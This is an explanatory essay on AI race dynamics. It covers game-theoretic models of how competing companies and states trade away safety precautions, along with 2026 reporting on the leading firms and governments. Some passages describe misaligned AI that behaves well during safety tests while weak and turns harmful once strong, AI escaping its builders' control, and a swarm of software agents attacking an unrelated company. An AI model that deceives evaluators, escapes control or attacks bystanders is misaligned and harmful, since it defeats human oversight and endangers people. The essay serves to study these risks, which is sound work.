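# How racing for control of advanced AI raises the risk of disaster, and what it costs every side

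## What are the factions racing for, and what could they all lose?

An AI race is a contest in which several factions each try to build advanced artificial intelligence before the others do. A faction is a company, state or group with shared values that wants advanced AI to serve its aims rather than a rival's. Companies may want customers, states may want military power, and groups with rival moral views may each want the technology to serve their own.

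Since about 2009, a few researchers have argued that every faction could lose the race for advanced AI, because the first to build it may be unable to control it. A faction can usually go faster by taking fewer precautions, but each precaution it drops makes that outcome more likely. Whether racing makes sense then depends on how much a faction gains by beating its rival, compared with how much it loses if haste ends in failure for everyone.

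### Two factions and three outcomes

Take two equally matched factions, A and B. Either A builds advanced AI first and keeps control of it, or B does, or the first system escapes its builder's control and pursues goals that no human faction chose. An escape of that sort is an *AI disaster*, and it defeats A and B alike, whichever of them built the system. To score the outcomes, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of such a race, gave a faction 1 for its own safe victory, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's safe victory. The letter *e* stands for *enmity*: how much worse a faction rates a rival's safe victory than its own. With an enmity of 0.5 the payoffs are these:

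| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins safely | 1 | 0.5 |
| B wins safely | 0.5 | 1 |
| AI disaster | 0 | 0 |

The 1 represents the *prize*, which is how much a faction values a future in which it controls advanced AI safely. The 0 represents a disaster, which may be human extinction, and marks the bottom of the scale rather than a neutral outcome.

Enmity is therefore a ratio, in which how much worse a faction considers losing to a rival than winning is divided by how much worse it considers disaster than winning. If a government had pictured disaster as a damaging accident and comes to see it as extinction, its enmity falls even though it likes its rival no better. At an enmity of 0, a faction does not mind who wins. In that case, as Tomasik (2013) remarked about Americans and Chinese in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, there would be no point in having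 the race. At 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider values above 1, at which a faction would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

When A and B compete over who wins, one side's gain is the other's loss. If ten percentage points of probability move from B's safe victory to A's, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.05. If the ten points instead come equally from the two safe victories and go to disaster, A and B each lose 0.075. A single decision, such as skipping a month of safety tests, can improve A's odds against B while raising the risk of disaster for both.

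How far factions go in racing depends on which *equilibrium* they reach, meaning a set of choices from which no faction gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two factions may both race because either would do worse by slowing down alone, even if both would do better by slowing down together. The *conflict cost* is the expected value a faction loses because all factions race instead of all holding back.

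If disaster has probability *d* and two equally matched factions, A and B, split the remaining probability evenly, each expects a payoff of (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2), where *e* is enmity. Suppose, for illustration, that disaster has a 5% chance when both hold back and a 25% chance when both race. At an enmity of 0.5, each faction expects about 0.71 if both hold back and 0.56 if both race. The conflict cost is the difference, 0.15, or 15% of the prize. Both factions lose this much, and neither improves its odds against the other, because they are as evenly matched in the race as they were before it.

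### Where the argument came from

Carl Shulman set out the main parts of this argument between 2009 and 2011, with states in mind more than companies. When Shulman wrote *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), several authors wanted regulation to slow AI and leave time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such regulation, and some pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

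The opponents' reply had some support in the military. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 described a discussion of the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. Their consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI despite its risks, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that some people accept the danger and still expect a race.

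In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong named three ways an AI race might differ from the nuclear arms race. All three depend on the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems become able to do AI research and design their successors, which then design their own, so that technical progress speeds up enormously.

Shulman and Armstrong argue that drones and other automated weapons do not upset the balance between great powers, because a state that lags slightly can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion would make a small lag matter much more. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of progress at the old pace. A rival a few months behind could then have weapons many technological generations older, and the leader might be able to safely disarm even a nuclear power. Such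 a lead is a *decisive advantage*, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. As evidence that leads of this length occur, Shulman and Armstrong cite the years in which the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The tests were years apart even though the Soviet Union benefited from extensive espionage. Five cases are few, however, and Shulman and Armstrong said that how quickly AI techniques would spread between rivals still needed to be examined.

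Another difference is that nuclear weapons are mostly dangerous when used, whereas AI might cause dangerous accidents during development. Drawing on an argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, Shulman and Armstrong noted that more resources and better defences help with almost any goal. A system with unintended goals could therefore behave well during safety tests, while it is weak, and do great harm once it is strong. *Misalignment risk* is the probability of a disaster caused by AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. Such a disaster also requires the AI to be powerful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

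Shulman and Armstrong thought people could very probably avoid such accidents with ample time and a careful central effort, but a race removes that time. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while only the winner would get the benefits of being first, so each racer has a reason to take risks that others share. Shulman and Armstrong also expected the least careful racers to lead, because a state that is optimistic about the risk will take shortcuts that a more worried state would refuse.

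History gives little guidance on what leaders would do if a decisive weapon carried a serious chance of ending the world, because no government has had to make that choice. Manhattan Project scientists did ask whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their informal calculations made it look extremely improbable. The formal analysis came only after the tests.

A *common rule*, meaning a limit on speed or a standard of safety that binds every racing faction at once, would be worth more for AI than for nuclear weapons, and harder to get. Shulman and Armstrong argued that states have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties, because one more nuclear power is tolerable in a world of stable deterrence, while one successful intelligence explosion endangers every other state through accident or domination. But compliance would be harder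 to verify. A bomb needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas AI research needs skilled people and computers, and both would have to be monitored intrusively across whole countries. Violations would also be harder to punish. States can sanction a country that cheats on a nuclear treaty, but one that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand sanctions. The benefits of ordinary AI also make any limit on it unpopular.

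The 2011 abstract also promised a game-theoretic model of the race. The 2013 model behind the payoffs above looks like its successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that Shulman contributed to the 2013 model while a research fellow there.

### Who is racing in late 2026

Only a few companies lead the race. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged in September that two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch them. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are among the pursuers. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the kind of gap that worried Shulman and Armstrong.

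Amodei's account of the danger resembles theirs in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for alarm: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines. OpenAI's leaders see danger even without misalignment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that a perfectly aligned AI may still be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that he saw two major risks: loss of human control, and a company, individual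 or country using powerful AI to impose its interests on others. The table's "rival wins" row covers the second risk, as it applies to everyone outside the winning faction.

Some critics agree that there is a race but doubt the leaders' account of it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees a contest for market share and investors' cash, which Anthropic is currently winning. If Karpf is right, the factions believe they are competing for something smaller than world-changing power and easier to divide. The race could still be just as dangerous, and Karpf himself calls it a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

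Governments are racing each other too, and fear of a rival is much more prominent among them than fear of AI itself. In September President Donald Trump said he worried about ceding America's edge over China and that winning would help address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS in November, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*; he had earlier called AI takeover a hoax. At a summit in Shenzhen later that month, he conceded that AI has "some bad elements" but rejected any global regulation. China's president, Xi Jinping, had said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Amodei shares part of the American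 worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a slower pace but wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

Trump's claim that winning reduces the risk departs from the simple table, in which the factions are equally matched and disaster is equally likely whoever leads. A faction that believes it is the more careful one will expect its own lead to lower the risk for everybody, so it can race with a clear conscience, and its rival may believe the same about itself.

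### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the first advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage, a disaster ruins every faction, and precautions slow development.

If a lead brought only a few years of strong sales, the runner-up would still get most of what it wanted and have little reason to take big risks. Experts have not settled whether a lead would be decisive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, contains differing views on whether human-level AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power available to more people.

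People disagree about how likely the shared disaster is and what value to assign it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, and that the median AI researcher surveyed sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and that "capture and centralized control" of AI is the biggest danger. Someone who agrees with LeCun would give the disaster row a low probability and worry about who wins. Surveys of opinion can't settle which man is right, because nobody has yet observed such a disaster.

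The zeros in the table are right only if no faction values anything about a world that AI runs for its own ends. Tomasik pointed out that the unsafe AIs might be better off, which counts for something if their satisfaction matters morally. Shulman and Armstrong were more doubtful, because such systems might lack individual identity, play, love and happiness. The zeros also apply only to outcomes that defeat everyone. The hijacked internet that Amodei fears could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave every government and most companies standing, so an accident of that size should score above zero.

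The assumption about speed concerns the *safety-performance tradeoff*, the speed or capability a developer gives up for each unit of added safety. If developers gave up nothing, even bitter enemies would take every precaution, since each would win as often as before and lose control of its own system less often. In what they called a first-pass analysis, Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of computing power, which lets AI systems work faster or in greater numbers. More of it accelerates research but also makes it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. Amodei holds that developers give up less than it seems, because responsible practices attract staff and sometimes customers, and competitors then copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,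 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic thereby induces others to race towards superintelligence as well. OpenAI described its September pause in training as a "real competitive cost".

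## Why would a faction cut the precautions that protect it too?

A developer that skips precautions to gain speed also endangers itself, so a sensible one would stop when the next cut would do it more harm than good. Armstrong and colleagues used their 2013 model to work out where that point lies. The factions in the model are development teams, which could be companies or states. Every team understands the danger and cares only about its own expected payoff, yet the teams can take so few precautions that disaster is more likely than not.

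### The rules of the race

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability, *c*, which represents how fast it could build advanced AI if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means slower progress, and the team with the highest score builds advanced AI first.

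If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended. The losers' precautions make no difference. As before, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is the same between all teams.

The number µ is the largest possible gap in capability between teams, divided by the capability a team gives up to be completely safe. If µ is 1, complete safety sets a team back by the whole gap between the strongest possible team and the weakest, so a weak team can beat a strong one by being careless. If µ is 10, complete safety sets a team back by only a tenth of that gap, and carelessness rarely changes who wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reused the model to study a pledge by AI firms to give away very large profits. They noted that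 the model applies not only to human extinction but to any disaster that leaves every firm with none of the prize, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed the teams reach an equilibrium. This could happen gradually, with each team cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts until none would gain by cutting further. They solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

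### When no team knows how strong it is

In this case, no team knows its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it. Since all teams have the same information, they all choose the same level of precaution *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

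Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs the same. Its score goes up by ε, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The probability of that is ε/µ, however many teams there are. Turning a loss into a win is worth *se* to the team, because its own win has an expected payoff of *s*, while a rival's win at the same level of safety has an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. The gain from the cut is therefore *se*/µ for each unit of safety given up.

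The cost arises when the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/*n*, and the winner's chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The cost is therefore 1/*n* for each unit of safety given up. The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, even the first cut in precautions isn't worth making, so every team chooses complete safety. If µ is below *en*, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

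With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 from complete safety gains about 0.01 and loses 0.005, so the cut is worth making. At *s* = 0.5, the same cut gains 0.005 and loses 0.005, so the team stops there. The probability of disaster is then 0.50, and neither team is more likely to win than it was at complete safety, because both made the same cuts. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.80.

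A team's concern for itself restrains it only weakly, because its own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins. With five teams, another team wins four times out of five, and then the first team's precautions don't matter. The team also ignores the harm its rivals suffer when it cuts precautions.

However, a team usually does not cut safety to zero, because winning is worth less as safety falls. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of online reading-group notes on a book by Nick Bostrom, makes this point about a similar model. If a team spends nothing on safety, the world it would take over is worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one. In the 2013 model, safety drops to zero only when capability hardly matters and µ is close to 0.

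Teams also hold back because each controls the risk from its own system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build AI, leaves out even this restraint. In that model, the shared catastrophe counts equally against moving first and waiting, so fear of it does not restrain either side.

### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A weak team will probably lose and so never face the consequences of its own carelessness. It therefore takes fewer precautions than a strong team, but never so few that it overtakes one, so the most capable team always wins.

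To find the equilibrium, suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so that *s* = *kx*. By cutting safety, a team can then beat any rival that was slightly stronger. Setting the gain from a cut equal to the loss, as before, gives *ke*(*n* − 1) = 1 − *k*, and so *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1, that is half of *x*. If µ is 1, the strongest possible team chooses a safety of 0.5. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the probability of disaster is 0.67.

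If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two, Δ, matters. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake it, which is Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1.

For example, if the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and it would then expect a payoff of 0.2 from winning. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety just under 0.3. It would expect almost 0.3 from winning and only 0.25 from losing, so it would overtake.

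Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could produce gives these formulas:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) if µ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |
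| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if µ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ] |

With µ = 1, the probabilities of disaster are as follows:

| Teams and enmity | No team's capability known | Only own capability known | Every capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
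| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. For two teams, the risk is zero at an enmity of 0.5, but that is exactly the threshold above which a team gains by starting to cut precautions. At an enmity of 0.6, the risk would be 0.17.

These numbers are high partly because the model makes disaster certain if the winner takes no precautions. Suppose instead that such a winner ran only a 10% risk. If there were two teams and neither knew its own capability or the other's, both would drop every precaution at either level of enmity in the table, because complete safety would lower the winner's risk by only 10 percentage points. The probability of disaster would then be 0.10, down from 0.50 at an enmity of 1 but up from 0 at an enmity of 0.5. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk than for its exact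 probabilities, which are not forecasts.

### Why more rivals and more knowledge can add risk

Adding teams raises the risk for different reasons, depending on what the teams know. If they know nothing, a team's gain from cutting precautions doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, but its expected loss shrinks with more rivals because it wins less often. If they know everything, adding teams narrows the average gap between the top two, from a third of the range of capabilities with two teams to a sixth with five. In that case, a team far behind the top two adds no risk, because the leader has no reason to fear it.

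If each team knows only its own capability, adding rivals makes a team of any given strength less careful. It also makes the winner more likely to be strong, and strong teams are more careful. The second effect is larger when µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. This exception is less important than it looks, because at that enmity five teams become safer than two only once µ passes about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging groups to merge. They thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not recall each other's capabilities.

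Another model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, suggests that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, more of it goes to speed.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is never safer when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, than when they know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. Once it knows more, it can cut precautions when cutting helps it most. If two teams with an enmity of 1 discover that their capabilities are only 0.05 apart, the leader's safety falls to 0.05 and disaster is 95% likely. If they are 0.8 apart, disaster is still 20% likely. With µ = 1, the close races raise the risk more than the lopsided ones lower it, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% when neither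 team knows anything.

When teams already know their own capability, learning each other's can also raise the average risk, depending on enmity and µ. With an enmity of 1, it makes no difference if µ is 1 or less, but it raises the risk at higher values. With two teams and µ = 10, the risk is about 0.01 if each knows only its own capability and about 0.10 if both know both. In the first case, the winner takes a risk only if its capability is below 2, which requires both teams to be that weak and has a 4% probability. In the second, the winner takes a risk whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, however strong they are, which has a 19% probability.

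When there is less enmity, knowing the rival's strength can instead lower the risk, for example from 0.56 to 0.42 at an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1. In a quarter of such races the leader is at least 0.5 ahead, which is enough for it to take every precaution, but it can only know this if it can see its rival's position. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, later found that openness can also reduce the risk when luck plays a large enough part in who wins.

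### Luck, accidents along the way and unequal rivals

In the 2013 model, the faction with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues built a more general version for two states, in which a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. This element of luck usually makes the race safer, because a state that cuts precautions may lose anyway.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important findings. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with its first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory only loosely. Publishing physics papers isn't a safety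 precaution, and the United States had entered the war by 1942, which would have made it hurry regardless of what it believed about uranium.

A more worrying simplification is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues reasoned that a team that rushes out a disastrous AI first has, by their definition, won. But a disaster could also happen earlier, during a test by a team that goes on to lose. The software agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer did so before anyone had won. That attack was no disaster in the model's sense, but it shows that harm can occur before the race ends.

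Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions count as well, and they found that this increases the risk. Some of the benefit of a state's precautions now comes when its rival wins, and a hostile state puts little value on that. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with µ = 1 and no luck, counting the winner's and loser's precautions equally raises the disaster probability in their formula from 0.50 to 0.75 at an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 0 to 0.25. The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which has usually taken fewer precautions. The 2013 model therefore probably understates the risk by counting only the winner's precautions.

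This model may be too pessimistic because it lets each team choose only once. A real developer can watch what its rivals do and change its mind, for instance if its leaders come to believe their next system could kill people. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously and can see each other's progress. The level of capability that counts as safe rises steadily, and both firms are in danger whenever the leader exceeds it. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is a race. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and when the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm can hold back because it can start racing again if its rival does.

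That restraint has no counterpart in the 2013 model, where each team chooses once and cannot respond to a rival's cuts. Fudenberg and Koh's model also differs in that safety research advances by itself at a fixed rate, and the firms decide only how far to run ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, as AI companies can with systems they have not yet released.

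Assuming that all rivals are equally hostile to each other is another simplification. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain rather than Germany. Rivals may also fear disaster to different degrees. In one version of their model, some states find a disaster more tolerable than others do, and their carelessness makes the other states less careful too. A democracy that greatly fears disaster chooses less safety if its rival is a less fearful autocracy than if its rival is another democracy. The claim that democracies fear disaster more is weaker than the rest of the argument, because it rests on an analogy with their greater care to avoid casualties in war. But any less fearful rival would have the same effect, whatever its form of government.

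The effect of unequal capability also depends on enmity. In the 2013 model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a wider gap always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of great powers that compete over risky technologies, the state that is behind will also hold off using the technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or its own capability is low. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals and raises it between bitter ones. A large lead is therefore less reassuring than the 2013 model implies if the laggard would do almost anything to avoid losing.

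### Does carelessness always buy speed?

The score *c* − *s* is based on the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. But an unsafe system may also perform worse, so a team could lose the race by neglecting safety.

Two models of AI races over many steps allow for this. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams spend more and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a setback that becomes more likely the more often they ignore safety. The setback hurts only the careless team, so a careful team can hope its rival has one. In the 2013 model, a rival's disaster ruins the careful team too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the public may find out that a team has ignored safety and refuse to use its products, leaving it with no earnings. Both penalties give a team selfish reasons to be careful. They describe faulty products and lost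 customers better than an AI that escapes everyone's control, because by then it's too late for customers to go elsewhere.

Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability were separate in practice. He said that many AI researchers seemed to care about safety and that customers might reward ethical companies. He also argued that safety and capability might improve together if AI came to work closely with people over long periods. One participant in the reading group replied that the cases worth worrying about are those in which incentives do not help.

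More recent evidence partly supports Brundage. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better tools for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. One of these tools, Petri, uses an AI to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour from a model in realistic conversations, and a second AI to score that behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that Petri gave researchers a measure they could work to improve. According to Rinehart, misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress.

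This is evidence against the idea that competition always makes AI less safe. But the model's assumption is about how much speed companies give up, and Rinehart gives no figures for that. He also calls xAI "a different story altogether", so the same market has not pushed every company in the same direction. He accepts that the trend may not hold for much more capable systems. Good scores are weaker evidence that such systems are safe if, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, an AI may behave well only while it is weak.

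If some precautions improve performance, the problem is limited to those that slow a team down. In the model, if complete safety slowed a team only half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ from 1 to 2. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster would fall from 0.50 to 0 if they knew neither team's capability, from 0.67 to 0.33 if each knew only its own, and from 0.67 to 0.42 if each knew both. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines µ, but suggested steering research towards methods in which recklessness gains a team little. Some precautions would still cause long delays. A company that stops training its best models for several weeks, as OpenAI did this year, loses those weeks to any rival that carries on.

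## Do better safety research and better information make the race safer?

In the 2013 model, a safety advance that makes precautions slow teams down less never raises the risk. It doesn't make a team that skips every precaution any faster, so it only shrinks the speed advantage of being careless. But a real advance might also let a developer build a more powerful system at a risk it already accepts, and a developer in a race has a reason to use it that way.

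### How a safety advance turns into speed

In a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues model developers that choose how safe and how powerful to make their AI. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version, explains the main results in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, where the competitors are mostly AI companies. Each company picks a point on a curve that shows the highest performance available at each level of safety. Higher performance improves the company's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely.

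A safety advance makes any given level of performance safer. A company can run less risk at the same performance, or use the advance to raise its performance. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called *risk compensation*. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually cancels only part of the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but that competition between AI companies can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance.

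A simple example, separate from the working paper's equations, shows how. Suppose two equally capable companies each have an enmity of 0.5, and each chooses a performance *p* of up to 4. A company's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *kp*, where *k* is the risk per unit of performance. Better safety research lowers *k*.

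When the companies are level, a little extra performance raises a company's chance of winning by 1/(4*p*) per unit. Winning instead of losing is worth *e*(1 − *kp*) to it, so the gain is *e*(1 − *kp*)/(4*p*). The cost is *k*/2, because half the time the company would have won anyway and now runs a higher risk. The two are equal when

*kp* = *e*/(2 + *e*).

The left side is the probability of disaster, and the right side doesn't contain *k*. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 20% however good safety research becomes, because the companies raise their performance to match. Better research lowers the risk only once they reach maximum performance.

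The result also depends on how performance turns into a chance of winning. Suppose instead that what counts is the absolute gap between the two performances, *p* − *q*, so that a company wins with probability 1/(1 + exp[−*m*(*p* − *q*)]), where *m* measures how much a lead of a given size matters. The same reasoning then gives *kp* = 1 − 2*k*/(*em*), and a lower *k* makes the risk higher. With *m* = 0.5, the two rules compare as follows:

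| Risk per unit of performance, *k* | Performance and risk if shares decide | Performance and risk if the gap decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0, 20% | 2.0, 20% |
| 0.09 | 2.2, 20% | 3.1, 28% |
| 0.05 | 4.0, 20% | 4.0, 20% |
| 0.025 | 4.0, 10% | 4.0, 10% |

If the odds of winning depend on the performance gap between the companies, one more unit of performance is worth as much to a powerful company as to a weak one, so as safety gets easier to achieve, both keep raising performance until they reach the maximum. If the odds depend on each company's share of total performance, each further unit improves them by less than the one before.

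Modeling Cooperation describes a net rise in risk as "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It requires both an advance that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins, the gap rule. The gap rule isn't unusual, though, since Emery-Xu and colleagues use it in their model of information. The first condition seems more doubtful, because a technique that controls today's systems may fail on much stronger ones. An advance that works only at moderate performance reduces the risk, since it makes moderate performance safer without making extreme performance more attractive.

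Companies that care little about safety probably run at maximum performance already, so they can't use an advance in safety research to go faster. Safety research therefore does the most good among the least careful companies, while a small advance among moderately careful ones may achieve nothing. This conclusion is weaker if the research also raises the maximum. Brundage's suggestion that safety and capability may improve together is therefore less reassuring here than in the 2013 model, because companies could then push performance higher.

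### When a safer technology tempts rivals to use it

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a safety advance can raise the risk even without the gap rule. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete to use a dangerous new technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Each state's knowledge has a fixed chance of rising each period, and at the highest of three levels the technology is completely safe. Waiting therefore makes a state safer, but it gives its rival a chance to win first.

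Suppose both states are at the middle level, with parameters from one of the paper's numerical examples. Each time a state tries the weaker version, it has a 45% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. With the powerful version, nothing happens only 5% of the time, and otherwise the state wins or causes a disaster. Each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period, and enmity is 0.3.

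If the powerful version carries a 22% risk of disaster, there is an equilibrium where both states use the weaker one. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, each state then expects a payoff of about 0.78, which would fall to about 0.77 if it alone switched to the powerful version. The race has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster.

Now suppose research cuts the powerful version's risk from 22% to 19%. A state that switched alone would now expect a payoff of about 0.80, so both states deploy the powerful version. The probability of disaster rises from 9% to 20%, and each state's expected payoff falls to 0.68. Research would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the race safer than it was at the start.

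The same advance helps if enmity is 0.6. Rivals that hostile deploy the powerful version even at a 22% risk, so cutting that risk to 19% lowers the probability of disaster from 23% to 20%. Safety research can therefore increase the danger between mild rivals while reducing it between bitter ones. At the same level of technical risk, though, mild rivals are never in more danger than bitter ones.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that the rivals have settled on the safest equilibrium available, and these figures depend on that assumption. At an enmity of 0.3 and a technical risk of 22%, there is also an equilibrium in which both deploy the powerful version because each expects the other to. States already stuck in that equilibrium would benefit from the advance, since research backfires only when it removes a restraint that the rivals were exercising.

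Stafford, Trager and Dafoe proved the result for tied states if the weaker version is moderately effective and carries little risk. Their calculations suggest that it also holds over a wide range of cases where one state leads. This fits badly with Modeling Cooperation's view that a net rise in risk is very unlikely. One reason for the difference is that states in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model choose among a few versions of the technology, so a small change can make both jump to a much riskier one. A company faces that sort of choice when it decides whether to release a system, but it can gradually adjust how many weeks it spends testing.

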